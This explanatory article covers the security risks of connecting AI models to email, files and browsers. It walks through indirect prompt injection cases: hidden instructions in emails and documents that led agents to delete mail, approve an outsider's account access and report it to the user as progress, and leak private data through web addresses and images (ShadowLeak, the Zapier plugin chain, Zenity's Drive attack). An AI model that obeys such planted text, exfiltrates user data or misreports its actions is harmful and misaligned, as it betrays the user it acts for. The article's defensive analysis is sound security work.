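# Security Risks of Giving Language Models Access to Online Accounts Through Browser Extensions and API Integrations

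## How a language model gets access to an account

An assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a product built on a language model. It answers a user and may use tools. Many people now connect one to their email, files, calendar or browser. The assistant can then look things up in those accounts, and often change things in them, with the user's authority. The security problem arises because strangers write much of what is in an account. Anyone who knows an email address can send text to that mailbox, and an assistant that reads the mailbox will read that text.

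### From text to action

A language model takes in text, and in recent products images, and produces text. OpenAI wrote in *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the post that announced the first outside tools for ChatGPT, that a model can only "emit text" unaided, and that a separate process has to carry out any instructions in the text. That process is ordinary software. When a developer connects a tool, the software adds a description of what the tool does and how to request it to the model's input. For example, the model might then write a request in that form to search the user's mailbox for messages from their landlord. The software recognises the request, runs the search and adds the results to the model's input, and the model continues from there.

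A language model can act in an account only by writing requests, which have no effect until software runs them. The model can write any request, so a developer who wants a firm limit has to build it into that software or into the service that receives the requests.

An agent is an assistant that takes several actions in a row towards a task, choosing each based on what it has just read. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026) describes the cycle for an agent that works in a browser. At each step, the software turns the current page into input for the model, the model returns one or more actions (open an address, click, type, finish), and the software performs them. The resulting page becomes the input for the next step. The user gives the task only once, at the start, so by the tenth step other people may have written most of the text the model is working from.

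### Two kinds of borrowed authority

To use a mail service, an assistant's software has to present something that the service accepts as coming from the user. There are two common ways to do this.

One way a language model can get access to an account is through a signed-in session, which is the browser state, chiefly cookies, that makes a website treat each request as coming from the user. A cookie is a small piece of data that the site stores in the browser after sign-in and that the browser sends back with every later request. Because the site checks the cookie and can't see who or what is clicking, an agent working in that browser can usually do whatever the user could do there, including sending and deleting mail and changing the account's settings. Browser extensions and agentic browsers both work this way. An extension is a small program added to a browser that can read or change pages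 within the permissions it was given. An agentic browser has a built-in agent that can read pages, click and type.

The other is a token, a secret string that usually gives access to whoever holds it. OAuth is the standard that lets a user give one service access to an account at another without sharing the password. The user approves the request on a page belonging to the service that holds the account, and that service issues the token. Access is divided into named permissions called scopes, such as reading mail or sending mail, so a token can allow much less than a session does. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026), ChatGPT never sees the user's password, and OpenAI keeps tokens out of the model's input so that an attacker has less chance of extracting them through the model. This protects the token from theft but does less to prevent misuse, because the software attaches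 the token to requests the model writes, and an attacker who can steer the model doesn't need to see the token.

A connector links an assistant to an online service through that service's API, the interface a service offers to programs. (OpenAI now calls its own connectors "apps".) Developers used to write separate code for each link between an assistant and a data source. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting assistants to outside tools and data, is meant to remove that duplicated work (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). A program called an MCP server gives the model a list of tools, and the model can then send requests to the server (Willison, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, 2024). Anyone can write an MCP server. OpenAI does not vet or certify the custom MCP servers that its business customers add to ChatGPT, and it advises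 them to connect only to servers they know and fully trust.

A local agent is a program that runs on the user's device and holds credentials for several services. It may use tokens, sessions or both.

Browsers already separate accounts on different websites through the same-origin policy, which was not designed with agents in mind. The policy stops scripts from one website reading the pages of another, so code on a recipe site cannot read the bank statement open in the next tab. (An origin is the combination of scheme, host and port in a page's address.) An agent can bypass this separation because it is not a script on either page. It can read the statement and then type what it read into a form on the recipe site, much as a person could with copy and paste. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for measuring how often this happens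 and reports that existing agentic browsers frequently carried data between sites in violation of the policy. This happened in benign settings as well as under attack, so a user can lose the separation between two sites even when nobody is trying to break it.

### Indirect prompt injection

In the first attacks on language models, the user typed something that made the model ignore its developer's instructions. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks by someone other than the user and named them indirect prompt injection. The attacker puts instructions in content the assistant will read, so that it follows the attacker instead of the user.

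The attack works because the user's request and the outside content reach the model as one stream of text. A conventional mail program displays the words of a message and never treats them as commands. A language model decides what to do next based on its entire input, and an instruction in an email is much the same kind of text to it as the user's instruction. The software can label each part with its origin, and developers train models to give the labels weight. But the model still has to interpret the label along with the rest of the text, and no mechanism guarantees that the label will override an instruction in the email. Greshake and colleagues compared letting a model process retrieved text to running arbitrary code.

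The attack also worked on a product in use. Bing Chat could read the open page from a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, and text on the page that was invisible to the user could steer its answers. Email makes the attack easier, because the attacker can send the text to the user instead of waiting for the user to visit a page. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* describes a user who asks for draft replies to meeting requests. One message looks like a vendor's enquiry but contains, in white text, an instruction to forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. Moving private data to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration. The user may not notice it, because the drafts still arrive as requested.

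Anthropic's testers got an attack comparable to this hypothetical one to work against an early version of the company's own browser extension. *Piloting Claude in Chrome* describes a message that posed as an employer's request to delete emails for security reasons. While processing the inbox, Claude followed the request and deleted the user's emails without asking for confirmation. After Anthropic added further defences, Claude identified the same message as a likely phishing attempt.

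One safeguard is to tell the model which text to obey. Hossen tested this on Claude Haiku 4.5, a model Anthropic offers more for speed than for difficult work. The test added an instruction that all page text was untrusted and that only the user's task could authorize an approval. Of 10 attacks meant to make the agent approve an outsider's access to an account, 7 still succeeded. With the same instruction, only 1 of 10 succeeded on another version of the test pages that had more explicit labels and wording. These are small samples on one model, but a safeguard whose strength depends on a page's wording is unreliable when attackers write some of the pages. Newer models resist injected text better than older ones. In November 2025, Anthropic reported large improvements of its own but wrote that no browser agent is immune.

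### The confused deputy

An injected instruction does harm in an account only because the assistant has the authority to carry it out. An assistant that does so is a confused deputy, the computer security term for a program with legitimate authority that another party leads into using that authority on the wrong object. The term comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), a brief account of a lost file that Hardy describes as "nearly true".

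Tymshare sold time on shared computers. Its users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to files there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the file for the debugging output. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records.

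No component had malfunctioned, and Hardy shows that the obvious fixes have problems. The compiler could refuse any file name in its own directory, but some users had a legitimate right to write there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files, and someone would have to keep the list up to date. Tymshare's engineers let the compiler state whether each request used its own authority or the user's, but they soon had applications that needed more than two authorities. Hardy attributes the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. He prefers to use capabilities, each of which both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A user without rights to the billing file would then have no capability to give the compiler, and knowing the file's name would not be enough to make the compiler write to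 it.

Hossen applies the story to browser agents. The user's session gives the agent its authority, but the page it is reading can determine how it uses that authority, such as which button it presses or which address it enters. In one test, the user asked only for a summary of a page about exporting billing data. An attacker had added a note to the page claiming that the work was stuck until someone completed an access review. The agent followed the link, approved a third party's access to the account, and reported the approval to the user as progress. Across this scenario and a second one, tested on two models without defences, the attack succeeded in all 73 runs. When a harmless note replaced the attacker's, none of 92 runs produced the unwanted action. Hossen ran these tests on a purpose-built server that asked for no further confirmation, so the results don't indicate how often attacks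 succeed against real services. They do show that a service has trouble noticing such an attack because it receives a genuine form from the real user's session.

The second scenario also shows why Hardy's solution is hard to apply to agents. The user told the agent to complete whatever setup tasks a guide listed as pending, and the page, not the user, chose the web address that would receive the account's billing events from then on. People give agents loosely worded tasks so that they don't have to specify every detail in advance, and an attacker can try to supply any detail they leave out.

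### From plugins to signed-in browsers

OpenAI announced ChatGPT plugins on 23 March 2023, with the first ones coming from companies including Expedia, Slack and Zapier. OpenAI limited its own browsing plugin to retrieving pages, so it could not submit forms. Its testers had already found that plugins without safeguards could perform prompt injection and send fraudulent emails. *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services* (Pinsky, 2023) announced on 19 September 2023 that Google's Bard, since renamed Gemini, could find information in a user's Gmail, Docs and Drive. In July 2024, Google opened a beta of the same three connections to its Workspace business customers (Google, 2024). Anthropic released MCP on 25 November 2024, with ready-made servers for services including Google Drive, Slack and GitHub.

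In 2025 developers began putting assistants in the browser. Anthropic launched its Chrome extension to 1,000 subscribers on 26 August, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* (2025), and opened it to all paying customers on 18 December. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that it came after Perplexity's Comet browser, Google's Gemini for Chrome and Microsoft's Copilot for Edge. On 21 October OpenAI released an agentic browser that could act on sites where the user was logged in, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025). OpenAI later scheduled Atlas to stop working on 9 August 2026. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT Atlas browser*, its replacements are a Chrome extension, a desktop app that can log in to accounts and download files, and a browser that runs on OpenAI's own servers. ChatGPT also has connectors for Outlook, Google Drive, SharePoint and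 GitHub, and businesses can add MCP servers. Anthropic offers Claude for Chrome, Slack and Microsoft 365 and a directory of connectors, and Google has put Gemini in a side panel in Chrome. Someone who wants help with a mailbox in late 2026 can therefore often choose between giving the assistant a token with a few scopes and letting it work in a browser that is already signed in.

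## Choosing between an extension, an agentic browser, a connector and a local agent

The route determines which credential the assistant uses, and therefore what an attacker could do by steering the assistant. The table compares one current product for each route: Claude in Chrome (extension), Comet (agentic browser), the apps in ChatGPT (connectors) and OpenClaw (an open-source local agent). The table pairs OpenClaw with a command-line tool (a program that takes typed commands) that Google publishes for Workspace, its suite of Gmail, Drive, Calendar and other services.

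| | Extension: Claude in Chrome | Agentic browser: Comet | Connector: an app in ChatGPT | Local agent: OpenClaw with Google's tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | The user's signed-in sessions in Chrome | The user's signed-in sessions in Comet | An OAuth token, usually for one user's account at one service | An OAuth token for Google, plus any other credentials the user has given it |
| Accounts it reaches | Every site where that browser profile is signed in, except categories Anthropic blocks | Every site where Comet is signed in | The connected account, within the approved scopes | Google within the approved scopes, other connected services, and often the user's files |
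| Can the user limit it to reading? | No, a session has no scopes | No, a session has no scopes | Yes, if the service offers a read-only scope and the app accepts it | Yes for each token, but files need a separate restriction |
| Where the work runs | The user's browser, with the model on Anthropic's servers | The user's browser, with Perplexity's servers choosing the steps | OpenAI's servers | The user's device, often with a remote model |
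| What the logs show | The site sees the user's ordinary activity | The site sees the user's ordinary activity; Perplexity may keep browsing history | The service can identify the app; OpenAI gives administrators usage logs | Google can identify the program; a record of local actions depends on the setup |
| How access ends | The user removes the extension | The user signs out of the sites in Comet | The user disconnects the app and revokes its grant at the service | The user revokes every token and deletes the stored credentials |

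### What each route hands over

Claude in Chrome inherits the user's authority over email, cloud consoles and source code all at once, as Borah explains in *Top 6 Claude in Chrome Security Risks to Model* (2026). Borah works for Akto, which sells security products for agents. In the extension's more restrictive mode, Claude lists the sites it expects to visit and waits for the user to approve the plan. Anthropic also blocks financial, adult and cryptocurrency sites. These measures limit which sites the agent visits, but they don't limit what the user's session allows on those sites.

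Comet looks much the same to a website. When a user asks it to find an item on Amazon, its assistant takes screenshots of the browser view, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives navigation instructions, according to The Fashion Law's *Can Companies Use Anti-Hacking Laws to Stop AI Shopping Agents?* The company that makes the browser may also keep a record of what the user does. Perplexity's privacy notice allows it to record browsing history when a user has a synced account, depending on the settings. Two users sued the company on 27 November 2026. They allege that Comet kept sending it the full address of each page they visited after they had turned off access to their browsing history, even when they had not opened the assistant. No court has ruled on the claims, and the public docket showed no response from Perplexity as of 30 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued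 for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*. Page addresses can contain search terms, and one of the two users had banked online and looked up medical conditions in Comet, according to CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet browser snoops on users who shut off tracking feature*.

An agent's browser can run in the cloud instead of on the user's device. By default, Gemini's browsing runs in isolated virtual machines in Google's cloud, and Google hands the browser to the user for some sensitive steps, according to its *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*. A cloud browser normally starts without the sessions in the user's own browser, so it can act only in the accounts the user signs in to there. However, those sessions are then held on the company's machines.

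With a connector, the user approves access to one service at a time. In a business workspace, an administrator has to make the ChatGPT app available before users can connect their accounts. OpenAI stores a longer-lived credential and uses it to obtain short-lived access tokens, so the connection works even when the user's computer is off. An ordinary app fetches data as needed during a conversation, and the data stays in the chat for as long as the workspace keeps chats. A "sync app" copies approved content into a search index and updates it every hour, even when no one is asking questions.

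An administrator connects one version of the sync app with privileged credentials that cover the whole organisation. OpenAI then uses its own copy of the file permissions to limit each employee to the documents they are entitled to see. An error in that copy could expose a colleague's files, which could not happen with a token limited to one user's files. Anyone approving a connector should find out whose credential it uses.

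Google's gws tool puts virtually all of Workspace behind one program, according to Techzine's *Google CLI simplifies Workspace for AI agents*. Previously, an agent that worked with mail, files and a calendar needed a separate API for each. Google first published gws as a developer example without official support. The program builds its commands as it runs from an API description that Google maintains, so an agent can use new API features without an update to the program. The token's scopes still limit what Google will accept, but if a user approved broad scopes after looking at the commands available that day, the agent may later be able to do more than those commands allowed.

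The agent also has the permissions of a program on the user's computer. Unless the user confines it, it can usually open the user's files, and some of those files may hold tokens for other services.

### One task by four routes

Suppose a user asks the assistant to find a flight confirmation in the mailbox and add the flight to the calendar. The task requires reading one message and creating one event, without sending mail, changing other events or visiting any other site. None of the four routes normally limits the assistant to that access.

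With a connector, the model requests a search of the mailbox, takes the flight number and times from the airline's message, and requests a new calendar event. This requires at least one scope for reading mail and one for writing to the calendar. Permission to read mail usually covers the whole mailbox, including password-reset messages and years of private correspondence. Permission to add events often includes permission to change and delete them. The connector may also come with tools the task doesn't need. An agent connected to Workspace through Google's MCP servers can delete calendar events, send Chat messages and edit documents, according to SecureAuth's setup page, *Google Workspace*. SecureAuth sells a product that lets administrators allow or refuse each of these tools.

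Claude in Chrome would open the mail site, search for the message, read it, and then fill in a form on the calendar site. To give it the least access, the user would create a separate browser profile and sign in only to the account that holds the mailbox and calendar. The agent then can't reach the user's bank or the employer's systems, but it can still send and delete mail and, with a Google account, open Drive. Borah advises companies to keep email out of agents' profiles, which would rule out this task.

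In Comet, the steps and the minimum access required are the same, but someone who uses it as an everyday browser will be signed in to far more than a mailbox. Screenshots add to the exposure because a page of search results also shows other matching messages, so Perplexity's servers may receive senders and subject lines unrelated to the flight.

OpenClaw could use three gws commands to search the mailbox, read the message and create the event. It needs the same two scopes as the connector. To keep it away from their files, the user would also have to run it in a virtual machine or a container, which separates a program from the rest of the computer. People install a local agent because it can combine services, so it will probably hold tokens for other accounts too. An instruction hidden in an email could lead it to use any of them.

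A user can also split the task. A connector with permission only to read mail finds the flight, and the user types the event into the calendar. This takes a minute, and the assistant cannot change anything in either account.

### Reach, limits and supervision

An agent in a signed-in browser can work on sites that offer no API, and the user doesn't have to set up each one. The same access lets it reach every site where the user is logged in, and no permission scope limits it to reading. The remaining limits depend on the agent's own software and on the user noticing what it does.

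A connector's scopes are a firmer limit because the service enforces them. If the model follows an injected instruction to forward mail but its token lacks permission to send, the mail service refuses the request. But a connector can run in the provider's cloud while nobody is watching, whereas an agent in a visible browser window gives the user a chance to see it go wrong. A connector's access can also last until someone revokes it.

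A local agent can have scopes as narrow as a connector's, and the user controls the machine it runs on. It is still the hardest of the four to assess, because it can access everything its tokens allow and every file it can open, and each service the user connects adds to that access. For the flight task, a connector with narrow scopes is the best choice if the mail service offers them. A browser agent makes more sense for a site with no API, preferably in a profile that is not signed in to any other site.

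### Google's rules for agents in Workspace

The company that holds the account may not allow every route. On 24 November 2026, Google announced that AI agents must connect to Workspace through its MCP servers or command-line tool, both of which it made generally available. Agents could previously use the same REST APIs (a common type of web API) as other programs. Conventional applications can still use those APIs (Help Net Security, *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents*).

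Google argues that it built the REST APIs for "human-paced apps where a valid OAuth token implied user intent" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Requires AI Agents to Access Workspace Through Approved Methods*). An agent's token shows that the user once connected the agent, but not that the user wants this particular email sent, which is the confused deputy problem again. Google therefore wants every request checked outside the model.

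The MCP servers cover Gmail, Drive, Docs, Sheets, Slides, Calendar, Chat and Tasks, and Google plans to add Keep, its note-taking service. They check each request against the organisation's permissions, classification labels and data loss prevention rules. The command-line tool is for agents that run locally.

Each outside agent needs its own OAuth client ID, the identifier a program presents when it asks for access, which lets administrators tell agents from conventional applications. The MCP servers reject clients that have not registered as agents. Before creating a client ID with Google, developers must configure the consent screen that users will see. According to SecureAuth, Google doesn't support the automatic registration that some other services offer.

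Sensitive operations need the user's confirmation, but sources describe this rule differently. Help Net Security reports that the servers and the command-line tool enforce confirmation for sending email, changing who can open a Drive file and making bulk edits. In Mynavi News' *Google Workspace、AIエージェントの管理を強化 Gmail送信やファイル共有に事前承認* (2026), the organisation's administrator sets the confirmation policy, and the email example covers only messages to people outside the organisation. Gerke, in *Google zieht die Zügel an*, also says administrators can require confirmation. An organisation should check its settings before relying on the prompt. Neither list of examples includes creating a calendar event, so the flight task might go through without confirmation.

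The Workspace AI Tools Addendum, a new set of contract terms, limits what the agent's developer may do with the data. Developers may not store raw Workspace data permanently, train models on it or scrape the APIs. They may keep derived material, such as search indexes and user profiles, for no more than 30 days. When someone disconnects the agent or revokes its access, the developer must delete both the user's data and the derived material. Google can refuse a request at its own servers, but it has less control over copies on a developer's machines, so these limits depend on the developer following them.

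Administrators can review agents' activity and revoke their access in the admin console. Google plans to give users the same controls, add approvals that expire, and let administrators and users block outside agents from particular emails, files and folders. Such blocks would help because a read scope usually covers everything.

Technical enforcement starts on 1 February 2027, but it may at first limit volume rather than block access completely. Gerke reports that agents still calling the REST APIs directly will have to stay within the quotas of the free Standard tier, whatever plan the developer pays for. An organisation therefore can't assume that every agent will be using the new interfaces as soon as enforcement starts.

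After the announcement, business customers and developers complained that the new controls could make it harder to build agents that use Google's applications, according to The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data*. Developers with many users also face new limits and charges. Playtech's *Google introduce o limită pentru agenții AI care folosesc Gmail și Drive* reports that the Standard tier allows 5,000 MCP requests a day for each project and each Workspace product, and that one operation can count as several requests. A developer serving 1,000 people from one project would have at most five Gmail requests per person per day, and the flight task needs about two, one to search and one to read. The paid Scaled tier has higher limits, but from 1 April 2027 Google will charge for MCP requests to Gmail, Calendar and Drive, starting with the first request.

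Google says that more than 99% of active developers are within the free quotas. That figure counts developers, not users, so many people could still rely on the few products that exceed the quotas. Google also sells an assistant that competes with the agents it regulates. This helps explain why developers object to Google deciding how they reach their customers' mail, but it doesn't make the safeguards less useful.

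The reported rules concern API access. An extension or agentic browser that clicks through Gmail's web pages uses the user's session without an OAuth client ID, so Google's servers have no separate identity to check, and the confirmations built into the MCP servers don't apply. A user who switches to a browser agent to avoid those prompts also loses the protection they provide.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

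Google can set conditions for API access because it issues the tokens. A company has less control when customers send an agent through its ordinary website. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over one such agent, Comet, which can log in to customers' Amazon accounts and place orders. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity needs Amazon's permission as well as the customer's.

Amazon argued that Perplexity broke the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California law by accessing its computers without authorisation. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon says that Perplexity agreed in 2024 to pause agentic shopping, then resumed it with an agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser. Amazon also said that Comet created security risks and that Perplexity had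 ignored repeated requests to stop. On this view, customers can decide what happens in their own accounts, but they can't give another company access to Amazon's computers after Amazon has refused it.

Perplexity argues that users have the right to choose the software that acts for them. It called the suit a "bald attempt" to block Comet because agents don't see Amazon's advertising, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*. Each company has a commercial interest in its position, since Amazon earns money from what shoppers see on its pages and Perplexity wants to sell an agent that shops for them.

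The district court initially sided with Amazon, and on 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's agent from Amazon's site. She relied on *Power Ventures*, a 2016 case in which the appeals court found that a company had broken the CFAA by continuing to use Facebook accounts after Facebook told it to stop, even though it had the users' permission. Under the March ruling, an agent's continued access could be unlawful "even where the user has granted the agent permission", according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026).

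At the appeal hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that one could see the user as giving Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then used to enter Amazon's computers. He added that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy, Stockopedia reported. But on 4 August, the Ninth Circuit lifted the ban in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), holding that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that this made Amazon unlikely to succeed under either anti-hacking law.

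The judges based this on how Comet works. The user's own browser communicates with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and return instructions but never contact Amazon directly. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the panel read that word to mean a person, not an AI tool. It also worried that a broader reading could expose individual users to criminal liability. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent*, the court expressly limited its holding to the record before it. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

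Amazon then turned to its contract with customers. On 20 September it began blocking Muse, a Meta assistant that shops for users, and showed those users a notice that an unauthorised agent's access violated the Conditions of Use they had accepted. Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta had said at launch that Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. Search Engine Journal's *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* points out that the contract binds the shopper, not Meta. If the user is the one accessing the site, as the August ruling suggests, the user may also be the one breaking its terms, and the site can still try to block the agent.

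On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court, and Perplexity asked the district court to dismiss it. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that at least one claim, about the actions of Perplexity's employees, might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). The latest ruling, reported on 1 December, removed parts of the suit but let Amazon's claims over the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). The August decision depended on the user's browser making the connection to Amazon, so it may not protect a company whose own staff or servers connect to the site.

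## Tracing how a message or document could leak the account

A stranger's text can make an assistant leak private data only if the assistant can also read something private and send something out. Simon Willison, a software developer who also coined the term "prompt injection", named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) and advised users to avoid it altogether. Before switching on a connector or a local agent, a user can check for the combination by listing the sources that outsiders can write to, the private stores the assistant can read, and the outlets through which data can leave. Every combination of a source, a store and an outlet is a path an attacker could try, so there are no paths if any of the three lists is empty.

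By June 2025 Willison had collected dozens of examples of these attacks, on products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the way data got out. But a user who connects tools from several vendors can create a leak that no single vendor can block. A single tool can also make an attack possible. GitHub's MCP server could read both private code and public issues, which anyone can write, and it could publish text in a pull request (a proposed change to a project).

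### Making the three lists

An attacker's text usually arrives in incoming mail, invitations, shared files or web pages. It can also be outside the body of these items. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) put theirs in the titles of calendar events and the subject lines of emails. Customer records, chat messages and PDF metadata can carry it too. An employer also has to decide whether colleagues count as outsiders. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* points out that a malicious employee could plant hidden text in every document they can edit and wait for someone to give one to ChatGPT.

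The list of stores should cover everything the assistant can read, even if the user plans to ask about only a small part. That means everything within a connector's scopes, or every file a local agent can open. The assistant's memory of earlier chats is also a store. Many accounts, such as mailboxes, are both a source and a store.

Outlets, the ways data can leave, are the easiest to overlook. Sending an email obviously moves data out, but opening a web page can too. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that requesting a page sends its full address to the site, and that sites commonly log the addresses they receive. An attacker who gets private data into the address of a page on their own server can read it in the server's log, whatever the page contains. Images can leak data the same way, because an app has to request an image from another server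 to display it.

A link in the assistant's reply normally leaks nothing until the user clicks it. But chat apps such as Slack and Telegram request the linked page themselves to show a preview. According to the security company PromptArmor, this request can send out data in the link as soon as the assistant replies, and OpenClaw used through Telegram is exposed by default. Anyone who uses an agent through a chat app therefore has to check that app's settings as well as the agent's.

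Permission to change an account can also let data leak out of it. The flight task in the previous section needed permission to add calendar events. If the tool for adding events also accepts guests, an injected instruction could have the assistant copy private text into an event and invite the attacker, and the calendar service would deliver the text with the invitation. Whether a tool that writes something can leak data this way depends on who else can see the result.

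### Counting the paths

For example, an assistant connected to one person's mail, files and calendar, with web access and permission to make changes, has four sources, three stores and five outlets. That gives 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 paths. The table shows what happens as the user removes capabilities.

| Set-up | Sources | Stores | Outlets | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web access and permission to make changes | 4: incoming mail, invitations, shared files, web pages | 3: mail, files, calendar | 5: web requests, sent mail, invitations to outsiders, file sharing, links or images in the reply | 60 |
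| No web access | 3: incoming mail, invitations, shared files | 3 | 4: sent mail, invitations to outsiders, file sharing, links or images in the reply | 36 |
| No web access, read-only permissions | 3 | 3 | 1: links or images in the reply | 9 |
| As above, and the app blocks remote images and unknown links | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Turning off web access removes both a source and an outlet. Read-only permissions, if the services enforce them, remove three more outlets. Telling the model not to send anything doesn't remove any outlets.

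Removing outlets is usually the best first step, because an assistant that helps with email has to read messages from strangers but can often do the job without sending anything. In the first set-up, removing one source would still leave 45 paths, while removing every outlet would leave none without limiting what the assistant can read.

Counting the paths is useful mainly because the user has to find them and can see which changes remove many of them. The count doesn't measure the probability of a leak, because an attacker needs only one path. A set-up with nine paths is no safer than one with 60 if the attacker was going to use one of the nine anyway.

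It also leaves out harm that needs no outlet. An injected instruction can make the assistant give a false answer, such as the wrong bank details for an invoice, and even the last set-up in the table allows that. Deletion needs only a source and permission to delete. Nassi and colleagues sent a calendar invitation that made Google's Gemini delete an event when the user asked for the week's schedule. To catch this kind of damage, the user can go through the sources again and pair each one with every action that changes or deletes something.

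### ShadowLeak

Radware's *ShadowLeak* describes a complete path through ChatGPT's Deep Research, a feature that spends several minutes reading web pages and connected accounts and then writes a report. Radware, a company that sells security products, tested it with Gmail connected and web browsing switched on. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker sent the victim an email that looked like ordinary business from a personnel department. Text that the victim might never notice told the assistant to find an employee's name and home address and to open a web address containing them.
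2. The mailbox already held a genuine message with those details.
3. Later, the user asked Deep Research to go through the day's email for information about a new employee. The user didn't have to open the attacker's message.
4. The agent read both messages, took the details from the genuine one and opened the attacker's web address with the details included. The attacker's server recorded them.

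The request in the last step came from OpenAI's cloud and never passed through the user's computer or the employer's network, so the employer's monitoring tools could not detect it. Nothing appeared on the user's screen, and nobody stole a token. A read-only Gmail scope would not have prevented the leak, because the agent only read from Gmail and the data left through a different tool.

Deep Research refused Radware's first, more direct attempts, so the researchers revised the email until it worked every time in repeated tests, though they don't say how many tests they ran. ChatGPT already restricted the servers from which it would load images, but Radware found no comparable restriction on the pages the agent could open. A firm limit on those pages would have stopped the request even after the email had deceived the model.

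Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware (2025) made it public on 18 September and called it a "zero-click" vulnerability, meaning that the victim doesn't have to click on anything the attacker sent. The attack still depended on the user making a request, but users connect a mailbox to make requests about their email.

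### Web addresses as an outlet

ChatGPT's first plugins had the same outlet two years earlier. On 19 May 2023, the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed a web page that led ChatGPT to read a user's email and send out a summary. Willison (2023), in *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen*, called it the first working demonstration he had seen of a prompt injection attack stealing private data through plugins. One plugin, WebPilot, fetched the attacker's page. Text on the page made ChatGPT use a second plugin, from the automation company Zapier, to get the latest email from Gmail. WebPilot then opened an address containing the summary.

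This attack passed from one tool to another. WebPilot could not read mail, so someone who reviewed only that tool would have found no private data to steal. A user has to make the three lists for every tool switched on in the same conversation, and redo them after adding another.

Zapier promptly added a confirmation step on its own side, according to *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained* on Rehberger's blog, Embrace The Red. The user had to be signed in to confirm. An ordinary confirmation link in the chat would have been useless because the attacker could have told ChatGPT to open it.

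OpenAI was slower to act on leaks through images. According to Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*, Rehberger reported on 9 April 2023 that an image in a reply could leak data, and OpenAI classed the report as "won't fix". OpenAI later added a check on image addresses, but Zenity Labs got past it in August 2025 with a poisoned document.

The document contained text too small and pale for a person to notice. When a user uploaded it to ChatGPT and asked for a summary, the text made ChatGPT search the user's connected Google Drive for API keys (secret strings that programs use to sign in to services) and put them in the address of an image. ChatGPT's check judged whether the image's host was reputable, and it accepted the address because the host was a well-known service. But the attacker rented space on that service and could read the keys in the requests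 sent there.

This attack showed that the source and the store can be in different places. The user thought of the task as summarising one file, but the connector gave ChatGPT access to the rest of the Drive. In Zenity's own account, the user uploads the document. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reported that sharing it with the victim was enough. Counting shared files as a source is safer in either case, since an assistant that searches a Drive may find them.

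OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025) dates the disclosure to 6 August. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* dates the repair to around the same month. It attributes the repair to the address-checking feature that Zenity had bypassed, so OpenAI probably tightened an existing check.

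OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address it had been given. Radware then found a way to get data out without altering any address, as part of an attack it named ZombieAgent. OpenAI's rule had not accounted for what opening an unaltered address can reveal to the page's owner.

Since January 2026 OpenAI has explained its safeguards in more detail. It keeps an index of addresses that its own web crawler has found, and ChatGPT can open those without further checks. An address that ChatGPT has just made up to carry someone's data is normally not in the index. If a request would send a third party information that the assistant obtained in the conversation, OpenAI either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation or blocks the request. According to Embrace The Red, attacks have become more complex, but OpenAI has not solved the problem.

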